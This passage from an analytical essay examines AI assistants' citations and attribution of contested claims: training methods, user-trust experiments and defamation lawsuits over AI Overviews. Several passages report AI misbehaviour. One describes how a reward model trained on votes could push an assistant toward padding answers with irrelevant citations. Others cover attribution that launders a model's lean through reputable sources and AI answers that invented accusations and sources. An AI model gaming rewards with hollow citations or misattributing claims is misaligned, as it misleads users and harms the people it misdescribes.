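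Such a list can also disguise where a model's views come from. Because the extra training is expensive, the source-aware study suggests applying it only to sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. The model would still learn from forums and partisan websites, but it could name only the approved sources. If the model leaned one way on immigration, it might have picked up that lean mostly from forum arguments but attribute it to Wikipedia. The training would then launder the model's views through reputable sources, though the developer may only have wanted to save money.

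### When people reward the appearance of good sourcing

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied which cited answers ordinary users prefer. On the study's website, a visitor asked a question, received answers from two unnamed models that could search the web, and could vote for the better answer. The researchers collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks. Answers with more citations tended to win.

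To find out whether citation quality mattered, they used a language model to check each cited page in about 800 conversations against the claim it was cited for. They then estimated how the number of citations of each kind was related to the votes, with zero meaning no relationship. The estimate was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

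These are correlations, and Miroyan and colleagues call for controlled experiments. An answer with many irrelevant citations may have won because it was more useful in other ways. But a reward model trained on these votes alone would probably score an irrelevant citation almost as highly as a supporting one, because it learns to predict votes whatever the reason for them. Irrelevant citations are much easier to produce, so training an assistant to maximize that reward could fill its answers with them.

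The votes could also affect which sources a model names. Users tended to prefer answers that cited social media and community platforms such as Substack, and were less likely to prefer answers that cited Wikipedia. The researchers suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too slow to cover recent events. That may be a good reason to avoid Wikipedia for a sports result, but a reward model could apply the same preference to questions about immigration or vaccines.

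WebGPT's raters were told to consider whether references supported the claims, and they spent about ten minutes on each comparison. Visitors who rate answers on a public website don't have to open any links. Developers can therefore reduce the problem of unchecked citations by paying for careful ratings, though even careful raters may miss evidence that the model left out.

Search Arena measured citations, so it can't show how users react to sources named in the prose. The effect could be stronger there, because a phrase like "In a 2022 study, Azoulay and colleagues found" sounds well researched before anyone has checked it and is harder to skip than a small link.

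### What training for contested claims would need

The methods described here reward a model for citing sources for facts, but none trains it to recognise when it should attribute a contested claim or to apply attribution fairly across the sides of a dispute. Menick and colleagues thought that contentious claims would probably need separate research, with social as well as technical expertise.

They suggest debate as a partial remedy for cherry-picking, as do Nakano and colleagues. In a debate, one model presents evidence for a claim and another looks for evidence against it. This could expose an answer that cites three studies and ignores seven others that disagree. But even on a settled question, the opposing model would look for an argument against the claim, and the judge would see one argument on each side. Koehler's experiments suggest this would make some human judges think experts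 are more divided than they are.

A more direct method would start with questions where the developer knows the balance of expert opinion, from a survey such as the Chicago panel or from a major review. The set would need to include both real disputes and settled claims that many people reject. If it contained only disputes, a model could get a perfect score by attributing every claim, and it would learn to hedge even on settled claims, such as those about the MMR vaccine.

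The grader would then penalize two mistakes. Let *a* be the penalty for attributing a settled claim as if it were open, and *b* the penalty for asserting a contested one. If the model estimates that a claim has probability *p* of being contested, the expected penalty is (1 − *p*)*a* for attributing it and *pb* for asserting it. Attributing is better when

p > a / (a + b).

If the penalties for asserting a contested claim and for hedging on a settled one are equal, the model should attribute a claim when it is more likely than not to be contested. If the first penalty is three times the second, the model should attribute any claim with more than a 25% chance of being contested. Developers would have to choose the penalties, which is partly a political decision. If they published the numbers, critics could object to something much more specific than a written rule about representing significant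 viewpoints.

To train a model to distribute its attributions fairly, a developer could give it a fixed set of documents, such as ten studies of which nine found job losses. The developer could then reward answers for stating that tally correctly, and check separately that they describe the named studies accurately, including their qualifiers. This would be better than scoring how closely the share of named studies on each side matches the share in the set, which works badly for short answers. If an answer names three studies, the closest match to a nine-to-one split is to name three that found losses and omit the one that didn't.

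The grader should also repeat each question with the documents in a different order. Yeginbergen and colleagues found that, on a set of biomedical questions, about 82% of citations were to the first two of five documents. A model that mostly cites the first documents could look biased or fair depending on which studies came first.

The grader should score the assistant's verdict separately from the attributed claims, as in tests of support. Without a separate score for the verdict in the reward, a model might learn to report the tally and never say what the evidence favours.

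Reliable labels would probably be the hardest part to obtain. Developers often clean up training data by keeping the majority's rating, and Menick and colleagues point out that this can erase a range of opinions. If six of ten specialists consider a question settled and four don't, the data should keep that split, because the model needs to learn that specialists disagree. Labels can also go out of date, as 2020 labels on the coronavirus's origin may have. Developers would therefore need to test the model on new topics, with current documents, to see whether it had learned to judge the state of the evidence or had only memorized a list of disputes.

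## What citations do to users' trust and judgement

An assistant could report every dispute accurately and still not help anyone judge what to believe. Researchers usually test whether citations help by adding them to some answers and asking people how much they trust what they read. Higher trust is an improvement in judgement only if people come to trust right answers more than wrong ones.

### Average trust and discrimination

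Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Without citations, users accept 60% of its answers, whether right or wrong, so they accept 48 right answers and 12 wrong ones. With citations, they accept 75% of both kinds, or 60 right answers and 15 wrong ones.

Researchers can measure discrimination by comparing two acceptance rates:

discrimination = acceptance of right answers − acceptance of wrong answers

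In this example it is zero with or without citations. With citations, users accept 75% of answers from an assistant that is right 80% of the time, so their average trust is closer to its accuracy. But they are no better at spotting errors, and they accept three more of them.

Accepting 12 more right answers and 3 more wrong ones could still benefit users overall. It would do net harm only if accepting a wrong answer did more than four times as much harm as accepting a right one did good. However, a notice that the assistant is right 80% of the time might have had the same effect without citations.

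Now suppose citations do help users judge, so that they accept 85% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones. They again accept 75 answers, but only 7 of these are wrong, and discrimination is 50 points. A researcher who measured only average trust could not tell this case from the previous one.

To judge an answer by its citations, users have to look at what it cites, because nearly all answers have citations. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), researchers told chatbots to cite their sources, and GPT-5 included at least one web address in 97.8% of its answers. Across the models tested, how often a model cited sources did not predict how accurate it was.

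### Links that raise trust whether or not they work

Li and Aral ran the largest test of whether links raise trust. They took nine answers from the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. Besides the five policy questions, the answers covered inflation, vaccines, climate change and jobs replaced by AI. One group of 785 people saw the answers with links, and another of 814 saw the same text without them. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a single trust score.

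Links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12 points. Both effects were statistically significant but small. The increase in trust was only 1.5% of the scale's range.

Some answers in the first group contained a bad link. Participants trusted these only 0.02 points less than answers whose links were all valid, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants whose answers had links spent about six seconds longer on each answer than those whose answers had none, but Li and Aral found no evidence that they noticed the bad links.

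Li and Aral conclude that references create trust even when they are hallucinated or broken, but their test was narrower than that. They compared good and bad links on seven of the nine questions, and replaced only one link in each altered answer. Five of the replacements were broken links, and two led to irrelevant pages. Participants who opened one of the other links would have found nothing wrong. The experiment shows that people rarely notice one bad link among several, but not how they would react if every link were bad.

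The inflation answer is more troubling. Google's summary recommended tax cuts and higher government spending, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about how governments fight deflation. This is only one answer, but links significantly raised trust in it even though the cited article could have exposed the error.

Links clearly raised trust in only one of the five policy debates, police oversight. They had no significant effect on immigration, gun control, taxes or health care. Perhaps people with firm opinions don't much care whether an answer has links. But the estimates for single questions are less precise than the overall one, and the experiment could have missed an effect as small as 0.09.

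### Random citations, and why people who check trust less

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. The researchers' website added no citations, one or five to each answer, depending on the participant's group. The citations appeared as numbers, and participants had to hover over one to see the web address. Some participants got relevant citations, which the site found by searching Google for pages matching the finished answer. Others got random citations taken from earlier participants' questions.

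On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations was not significant.

The researchers say in their summary that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their figures support this only weakly. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, they estimate that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that random ones scored 0.27 points lower than that. This leaves a gain of about 0.13 points for random citations over none. They report no direct test of this gain across all the answers, and a rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that it could easily be due to chance.

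The gap in trust between random and relevant citations is hard to explain. Both kinds looked the same until a participant moved the mouse over one, and participants did that for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. Those checks alone could explain the 0.27-point gap in average trust only if each had lowered the answer's rating by about 2.7 points. But answers with random citations that participants had checked averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all cited answers. Part of the gap may come from differences between the people in the two groups. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all of the study's effects look more certain than they are.

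Participants who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. Checking may expose weak answers, but Ding and colleagues did not randomly assign participants to check. People who already doubted an answer had more reason to look at its source, so the distrust may have come first. Ding and colleagues favour this explanation, having hypothesised that trusting someone means not monitoring them and that checking is therefore a sign of low trust. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, also reports that people who trusted the AI less made more use of the underlying evidence. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

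People's ratings of the chatbot's next few answers did not fall after they discovered an irrelevant citation. This also suggests that checking did not cause the distrust, since a loss of trust in the chatbot should have lowered those ratings. To measure the effect of checking, researchers would have to choose at random which answers participants must check.

### When sources help people catch errors

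Unlike the two experiments above, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared users' trust in right and wrong answers. The researchers gave 308 US adults eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from an invented AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers included an explanation, some included three links, some had both and some had neither. Participants then gave their own answer, and the researchers counted how often it agreed with Theta's.

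| What Theta gave | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

When people saw only the answer, discrimination was negative, because they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible. Adding sources to a bare answer raised discrimination by 16.2 points, because people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. This is the best evidence that citations can improve judgement as well as trust.

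The improvement was smaller when answers included an explanation, as assistants' answers usually do. Adding sources to these answers raised discrimination by 7.6 points, and participants still accepted 76.9% of the wrong ones.

Theta's sources were also unusually good. All were real and relevant, and most were accurate, even when the answer was wrong. A participant who opened the links about Brazil could find both populations there and see that Theta had made a mistake. Kim and colleagues warn that bad sources might do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

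On a contested question, even good sources may not reveal that an answer is misleading. A user who opened the three hand-picked studies of job losses would only become more confident in a one-sided answer. Sources helped Theta's users because they contradicted its wrong answers. If an assistant picks sources to match its conclusion, users won't find that contradiction when they read them.

Kim and colleagues also found that people can catch some errors without opening any sources. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers were contradictory. Its answer to the Brazil question was "yes", for example, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one. An assistant that names conflicting studies in its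 text also makes the conflict visible to every reader, although Kim and colleagues did not test this.

### How often people open sources

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, each participant saw four answers with links, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Participants opened at least one link for 26% of these answers. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. As with Ding and colleagues, the researchers did not choose who would check, so the people who clicked may also have been more careful in other ways.

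He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, observed even less clicking, although their topics were policy disputes. They asked 394 people to discuss one of three questions with a chatbot, such as whether the United States should provide universal health care, and then write a short essay. They told participants to use credible and accurate information. Participants clicked on an average of 0.32 to 0.85 sources per session, depending on how the page displayed the sources.

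Layout had a much larger effect on how often people moved the mouse over a source, which was about 24 to 27 times when the page kept the source details in view and 4 or 5 times when it hid them. Some of that difference may be accidental, because a mouse is more likely to cross a large panel than a small citation number.

People check sources more when someone is watching. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues had 16 people think aloud over a video call while using ChatGPT, and the source-clicking rate was 64%. Surveys also suggest more checking than these experiments recorded. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US AI users, most of whom said they verify answers at least some of the time. The survey and the experiments may both be accurate, since someone who checks one answer in ten does verify some of the time.

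None of these figures comes from people using an assistant for their own purposes. Someone facing a medical decision might check far more than a paid participant answering trivia, and someone who is just curious might check less. But developers shouldn't assume that most users will open the sources. This is one argument for attribution in the text, since a user who reads "a 2010 study of Black men's employment found" learns something about the evidence without clicking.

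### Making sources easier to check

If people rarely open sources, a developer could bring the evidence to them. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of doing this. They asked 162 people to check answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third had another AI system's explanation of why the answer was right or wrong.

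The researchers report how many answers each group accepted and how many it judged correctly. With 30% of answers wrong, the two acceptance rates follow:

acceptance of right answers = (accuracy + acceptance − 0.3) / 1.4

acceptance of wrong answers = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

The group with the full article judged 85.7% of answers correctly and accepted 71.5% of all answers. These rates imply that the group accepted about 91% of right answers and 26% of wrong ones.

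| Material for checking | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) | Seconds per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 65 | 45.8 |
| Three passages | 84% | 19% | 65 | 33.0 |
| AI explanation | 98% | 59% | 39 | 25.4 |

The passages cut the time people needed by more than a quarter without making them worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The AI explanations saved more time, but people who relied on them missed most of the errors. They also trusted the AI's answers most, rating their trust at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for people given the full article and 4.3 for those given the passages. A company that chose the design users trusted most would have chosen the one that left them worst at catching errors.

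Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify each answer, though it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong instead. An explanation that also gave reasons against the answer might do less harm. The study excluded people who hadn't looked at the material, so the results describe users who check. Many of the errors were large, such as placing a Scottish study in Canada. A short passage might be less useful for finding a missing qualifier, because the qualifier could be elsewhere in the article.

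In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 26 media professionals to develop climate stories with an AI assistant that quoted from research documents. To show which quotations needed checking, one version used software to compare each quotation with its source and underline it in green for a strong match, yellow for a partial match or red for a weak one. Clicking on a quotation opened the source at the relevant passage.

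With the underlines, participants moved the mouse over citations and quotations an average of 21.4 times, compared with 3.5 without them, and they looked more often at the doubtful quotations than at the well-matched ones. They also opened an average of 2.6 sources instead of 1.8, but this difference was not statistically significant. The warnings were mostly accurate. The researchers checked by hand the 84 quotations that the software had marked yellow or red and found that 79 were wrong.

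Trust in the assistant also rose, from 4.58 to 5.11 on a seven-point scale. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether people accepted fewer of the false quotations, so they couldn't tell whether the additional trust was deserved. But directing users' attention to the quotations most likely to be wrong is a promising way to help them tell accurate quotations from false ones, because they don't have to check every quotation.

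Some direct evidence for easier checking comes from chatbots that answer questions about data. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations to the steps of the analysis behind each claim. In one experiment, people rated correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. In another, people appeared to rate incorrect claims as less accurate with the citations than with either no explanation or computer code. The paper suggests that the steps were easier to follow than code because they appeared in a floating window. These results would be expected if the citations helped people tell correct claims from incorrect ones, but a claim about what economists think, unlike a claim about data, usually has no correct answer that a user can trace.

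More visible sources could also make answers to contested questions more persuasive. He and Liu found that participants who saw sources in a sidebar next to the text shifted more towards agreeing with the proposal they had discussed than participants who saw no sources. The effect is uncertain. They tested several layouts and outcomes, and their model lets the effect of each layout vary with the number of citations, so their estimate strictly applies to a conversation with no citations. They also don't report how balanced the chatbot's answers were, so the shift could have been a reasonable response to good evidence or a sign that well-displayed sources make any answer more convincing.

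### Stating uncertainty instead

An assistant could say how sure it is, with or without naming sources. Li and Aral tested a version of this by highlighting parts of the answers. Participants learned that green meant Google had found similar content elsewhere and orange meant it had found different content or nothing relevant. The researchers used orange for claims when they had found conflicting evidence online, so it was close to a label for contested claims.

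The highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points, a larger effect than links had, and lowered willingness to share by 0.18. Answers with only orange highlighting scored 0.34 points lower on trust than answers with both colours. Li and Aral conclude that showing confidence reduces trust whether that confidence is high or low, but they did not test green highlighting alone.

Lower trust would be appropriate if it fell on the disputed claims, but Li and Aral asked for ratings of whole answers, so they couldn't tell whether it did. Highlighting significantly reduced trust in the answers about vaccines and climate change, but not in those about immigration or gun control. A specific claim can be doubtful even when the field is largely settled, and the vaccine answer did contain a mistake about ages. Still, the result is a warning that a label meant for contested details can make people doubt a whole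 answer on a subject where scientists mostly agree.

Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study of warnings, in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people less likely to rely on wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones. If acceptance of both kinds fell by the same amount, people would be no better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the warning would have the opposite effect to the citations in the opening example. The wording of a warning may also matter. Irons and colleagues describe a different experiment in which first-person hedges by the AI reduced trust and increased users' accuracy.

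Users also disagree about what a stated confidence means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people and showed them chatbot answers labelled with percentages. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was right, and some as how closely the answer followed its source. Several switched between these meanings during the interview.

The percentage is also ambiguous when the question is contested. An assistant could be 95% sure that economists disagree about the minimum wage and only 55% sure which side is right. A user who hears only "I'm 55% sure" can't tell whether the evidence is thin or experts have studied plenty of it and reached different conclusions. Naming the sides shows that experts disagree, but not how strongly the evidence favours either side. An assistant could report who disagrees and then state how confident it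 is in its own verdict.

Users might learn from experience how far to trust an assistant's citations or confidence, but only if they find out when it was wrong. Warren and colleagues tested several kinds of confidence and source labels on 5,151 people, using questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. The labels slightly affected how participants rated the chatbot, but the effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct.

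In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without such feedback. Participants discussed science, logic and probability questions with an AI assistant that was either always right or always wrong. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the unreliable assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%. The assistants did not differ in their citations, so the experiment doesn't show whether sources could replace feedback. But users of a real assistant rarely get feedback on contested questions, such as how immigration affects jobs, so they would have little chance to learn that its selection of sources is slanted.

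### The missing experiment

None of the studies described here tested AI answers that attribute contested claims in their text. Li and Aral, Ding and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues added links to answers without changing the wording. The study by He and Liu used controversial topics but varied only how the page displayed the sources. The experiments on journalists who settle factual disputes are closer in subject, but they used news stories.

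Naming a source could help more than linking to it, because it could give people who never click a reason to doubt a weak study. It could also do more harm, since the Search Arena votes suggest that users like answers partly because they look well sourced.

A direct test could use statements on which the Chicago panel of economists has voted. Each participant would read answers in one of several formats:

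- an assertion without sources
- the same assertion with links
- an answer that names economists in the text
- an answer that names economists and gives the panel's percentages

Half the answers in each format would describe the field fairly. The other half would mislead without any false sentences, for example by naming only economists who think a higher minimum wage reduces employment, when the panel was almost evenly split. Participants would say whether they accepted each answer as a fair account, estimate what share of the panel agreed with the statement, and give their own opinion before and after reading. Discrimination would be their acceptance rate for fair answers minus their acceptance rate for misleading ones. A baseline group would read no answer.

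If attribution helps users judge claims, users who see answers that name economists should be better than those who see answers with links at telling accurate answers from misleading ones and at estimating the panel's vote. If attribution mainly makes the assistant's own lean look like expert opinion, naming economists should lead users to accept more of the misleading answers and change their opinions to match. The researchers could then add a verdict to some answers, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, to test whether naming economists on both sides helps users resist a wrong verdict.

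The experiment would have to be fairly large, because a difference in discrimination combines four acceptance rates, each with its own error. If people accept about 70% of answers, the usual 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two formats would require about 2,600 judgements of fair answers and 2,600 of misleading ones in each format. If each person judges ten answers and the judgements are independent, that is roughly 530 people per format. Li and Aral had about 800 in each of their groups.

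## Who answers for an attributed claim

A user who discovers that an answer misled them needs someone to hold accountable. This must be a person or organisation that others can identify and challenge, that has to give reasons, and that can correct the record or face consequences for being wrong. When an assistant attributes a claim to economists, the economists can give reasons for their finding, but they can't edit the answer. The assistant can produce reasons but faces no consequences if they are bad. The developer can correct the system and pay damages, but usually nobody there has read the answer.

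### Who speaks in an attributed sentence

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) distinguished three roles that the word "speaker" combines. The animator utters the words, the author chooses them, and the principal is committed to what is said. One person often fills all three roles, but someone who reads a deposition aloud is only its animator. *Participation* (Goodwin, 2004) gives the example of a press secretary who delivers a speechwriter's words on behalf of a head of state.

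Suppose an assistant writes, "Borjas and colleagues found that immigration lowered the employment of Black men in the skill groups it enlarged." The economists are committed to the finding, but the model selected the paper and wrote the sentence. Unlike a head of state with a spokesperson, they didn't appoint the assistant and can't dismiss it. *Interactive Footing* (2007) describes how a person who recounts someone else's remark also takes a stance towards it. An assistant's answer conveys a stance too, because naming a study implies that it is relevant and worth taking seriously. The economists aren't committed to that implication. If anyone is, it is the developer.

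In *Asserting* (2019, first published in 1983), the philosopher Robert Brandom describes asserting a claim as letting others rely on it and taking on a duty to justify it if someone challenges it. Anyone who relies on the claim can repeat it and pass challenges back to the original speaker. If that speaker can't justify the claim, the people who repeated it have to defend it themselves.

An assistant that asserts a claim and links to a paper passes any challenge to that claim on to its source. If a user asks how anyone knows that immigration lowers employment, the assistant can refer them to Borjas and colleagues, who have data and a method to defend. If other economists showed that the method was faulty, the assistant would need another justification for the claim.

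The assistant claims less when it attributes the finding, but it still has to defend its own part of the answer. Borjas can't explain why the assistant named a paper from 2010 and left out the National Academies' review, why it dropped a qualifier, or why it used a result about Black men to answer a question about citizens in general.

Brandom's account also depends on failure having consequences. People who fail to justify a claim lose authority with those who saw them fail. An assistant may concede an error to one user and repeat it to the next, because a conversation doesn't normally change the model's parameters. Only the developer can make sure that a correction one user wins also reaches other users. The reasons an assistant gives for a claim may also be unrelated to why it produced the claim.

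### What news agencies still answer for

In *The International News Services* (1986), the journalist Jonathan Fenby wrote that news agencies traditionally report "at a reduced level of responsibility" because they attribute their information to spokespeople and other sources. Attribution alone doesn't let the developer of an AI assistant claim the same, because agencies still keep a good deal of responsibility for what they report. An editor approves the story, thousands of customers receive the same text, and the agency sends them a correction if the story is wrong. The agency can also be taken to court, which is partly why Reuters warns reporters that they remain responsible for what their named sources say. An assistant's answer normally goes to one person without an editor reading it first, and the next person who asks may get different wording.

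### Repeating a libel

In US and English law, attribution generally doesn't protect someone who repeats a libel. Suppose a newspaper prints "Smith's neighbour says that Smith stole the money", and Smith stole nothing. The newspaper can be liable as if it had made the accusation itself, even though the neighbour did say it. Lawyers call this the republication rule. It exists because repeating an accusation does further damage, and the damage may be worse when a respectable newspaper repeats it.

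Smith would still have to show that the newspaper was at fault. In the United States, a private person usually has to prove at least negligence. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

US law has a few exceptions to the republication rule. The fair report privilege protects an accurate and fair account of official proceedings, so a newspaper can summarise the accusations in a lawsuit even if they turn out to be false. Some courts also recognise a privilege for neutral reporting, which comes from *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977). In that case, a federal appeals court threw out a libel verdict against The New York Times, which had reported the society's charge that scientists who defended the pesticide DDT were being paid to lie. The court held that a newspaper may accurately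 report a serious charge by a responsible, prominent organisation against a public figure, even if the reporter doubts it. Other courts have rejected this privilege, and the Supreme Court has never adopted it.

A publisher that endorses an accusation it reports loses the *Edwards* protection. The law therefore gives developers some reason to have their assistants report both sides of an accusation against a public figure without endorsing either. That reason doesn't apply to questions like how immigration affects jobs, because answering them doesn't involve accusing anyone.

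Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act changes the republication rule online by protecting websites from liability for content that others provide. A search engine that displays a libellous sentence from someone else's page is generally safe, although a newspaper that printed the same sentence might not be. Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with law professor Eugene Volokh, explains why this protection does not extend to AI-generated content. On that view, responsibility depends on who composed the words, the role Goffman calls the author. Google can display a newspaper's sentence, but it answers for a sentence that its own model writes about the newspaper.

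### Wolf River Electric v. Google

In *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. In September 2024, employees found an Overview that began "According to recent news reports" and stated that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River for deceptive sales practices. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the attorney general had never sued Wolf River.

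The Overview listed four sources, and Wolf River Electric alleges that none of them reported such a lawsuit:

- The Minnesota Star Tribune had published an article about hidden fees that homeowners faced when they bought solar panels.
- A customer had reviewed the company on Angie's List, which is not a news report.
- The attorney general had published an announcement in April 2022 that listed ten parties in a solar lawsuit, none of them Wolf River.
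- KROC News had covered the same lawsuit without mentioning Wolf River.

Google's system seems to have combined a real lawsuit against other firms with material about a company in the same trade. The sentence it built from the four pages could be false even if all four were accurate. The system attributed the claim to news reports, though on this account no reporter had made it. A customer who asked the Star Tribune would have learned only that the paper had never reported a lawsuit against the company, so Google had no source to which it could refer a challenge.

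The exceptions to the republication rule wouldn't help much here. If the attorney general had sued Wolf River, the fair report privilege would probably have covered an accurate summary of the accusations, whether or not they were true, but there was no lawsuit. The neutral reporting exception requires that somebody made the charge being reported, and nobody had made this one.

The attribution may also have made the damage worse. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the company's account of a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract after seeing the claims on Google. The chief executive had assured the customer that the claims were false. The customer had to weigh that assurance, from someone with a financial interest in the sale, against a statement that seemed to have four independent sources.

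Wolf River sued in state court in March 2025 and later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. Google moved the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back in January 2026 because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it. No court appears to have ruled since then on whether the Overview was libellous, so Wolf River's allegations remain unproven. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, describes the case as considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because Wolf River is apparently not a public figure and seems to have evidence of lost business.

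### Rulings in 2026

A court in Munich went further than any US court in these cases. Two publishing companies sued Google over AI Overviews that linked them to scams. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that the court looked at how the system had built its answers. The system had combined material from several websites under its own headings, such as "characteristics of the alleged fraud scheme", which produced an independent answer that no single source contained.

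Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to Richard Connor of the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, the judges rejected this because the Overview was "a self-contained statement" and gave readers no sign that it was unreliable. They ordered Google to stop spreading the claims. The University of Technology Sydney (2026) explains that the order is a temporary injunction. Google said it would appeal. By late October, Forrester had counted two German courts that treat AI answers as the platform's own speech (*Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, 2026).

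The US cases have mostly been about whether a lawsuit can proceed. In July, Judge Adams (2026) in Delaware refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's AI products invented accusations of sexual assault and other crimes, and invented sources for them. At this stage the judge had to accept the allegations as true, so the ruling doesn't find Google liable. Google also assumed, for this motion only, that an AI system's output can be defamatory, so the judge didn't decide that question.

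Starbuck's account shows how hard it can be to find someone who can correct an answer. In December 2023, he posted on the social network X asking Google for a correction, and an employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024, she wrote that she had tried and failed to help and had resigned. Starbuck sent Google's lawyers two letters in the summer of 2025. His suit lists 22 statements that Google's AI allegedly made in roughly the two months after the second letter.

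A federal judge in Illinois let part of a similar case go forward in September. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the claims of James Keene, a former FBI operative. Keene alleges that an Overview described him as serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", and that the Wikipedia article did not say so. The description fits Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer whom Keene befriended in prison for the FBI, so the system may have confused the two men, a kind of error Forrester calls entity conflation.

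Keene counts as a limited public figure and must prove actual malice, so his case depends heavily on what Google knew. He alleges that he complained in May 2025, that Google apologised privately and blamed its AI, and that false statements kept appearing until September 2026. Starbuck's letters could also help show that people at the company knew about the false statements, which is easier than showing that a model knew.

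Developers have also won cases. *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) discusses that of Mark Walters, a radio host who sued OpenAI. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and it replied that the complaint accused Walters of embezzlement. The complaint didn't mention him. In 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and didn't believe the answer. This reasoning would be harder to apply to Wolf River, whose customers allegedly did believe what they read.

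### Whether attribution sheds responsibility

Developers seem likely to use attribution to deflect complaints. In Munich, Google pointed to its links. According to Bot Mutiny, Google argued in Keene's case that Overviews are starting points for research and that a disclaimer warned of mistakes. OpenAI offered a milder version of this defence when it replied to NPR about the imitation local news sites. These replies all leave the checking to users, few of whom open the sources.

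Still, a named source makes an answer much easier to challenge. Wolf River could rebut the Overview source by source and show where the story of a lawsuit probably came from. Without named sources, the company could have denied the lawsuit but would have struggled to explain the error. Attribution also gives the source a reason to object. If Google credits the Star Tribune with a false story, the newspaper has its own reputation to protect. Researchers, too, could not have measured how often assistants misreport their sources without knowing which ones the assistants had cited.

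Attribution therefore helps outsiders hold developers responsible for misquotation. It helps much less with slanted selection of sources, and libel law doesn't address it, because a plaintiff has to show that a statement was about them. An assistant that named only studies finding that immigration causes job losses could mislead millions of users without defaming anyone. Immigrants could not normally sue, because US courts rarely treat a statement about a large group as being about its individual members, and an economist whose paper the assistant left out has no claim either.

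### Records and corrections

Keene's exhibits appear to be screenshots, and his complaint names other people who saw similar results. Wolf River quotes several Overviews that describe the imaginary lawsuit differently. In one, the attorney general sued the company in 2022 along with other solar firms, and in another the company was one of several lenders, though it doesn't lend money. People in this position have to hope that they or someone they know saved the answer.

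Developers could keep a log of each answer, with the version of the model, the documents it retrieved and the passages it cited. If the log also included search results that the answer left out, outside auditors could check for slanted selection, as developers already can. The log wouldn't prove that the model relied on the passages it cited. It would also contain people's private questions, so developers should let users release their own records and should give outside auditors only samples without names.

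Public corrections are harder for an assistant than for a newspaper, which can add a note to the article. A developer could publish a page listing each serious error, the source that the assistant misreported and the date of the fix. It could also notify the logged-in users who received the false answer, which most newspapers can't do. Google's alleged private apology to Keene would not have reached people who had already read that he was a murderer.

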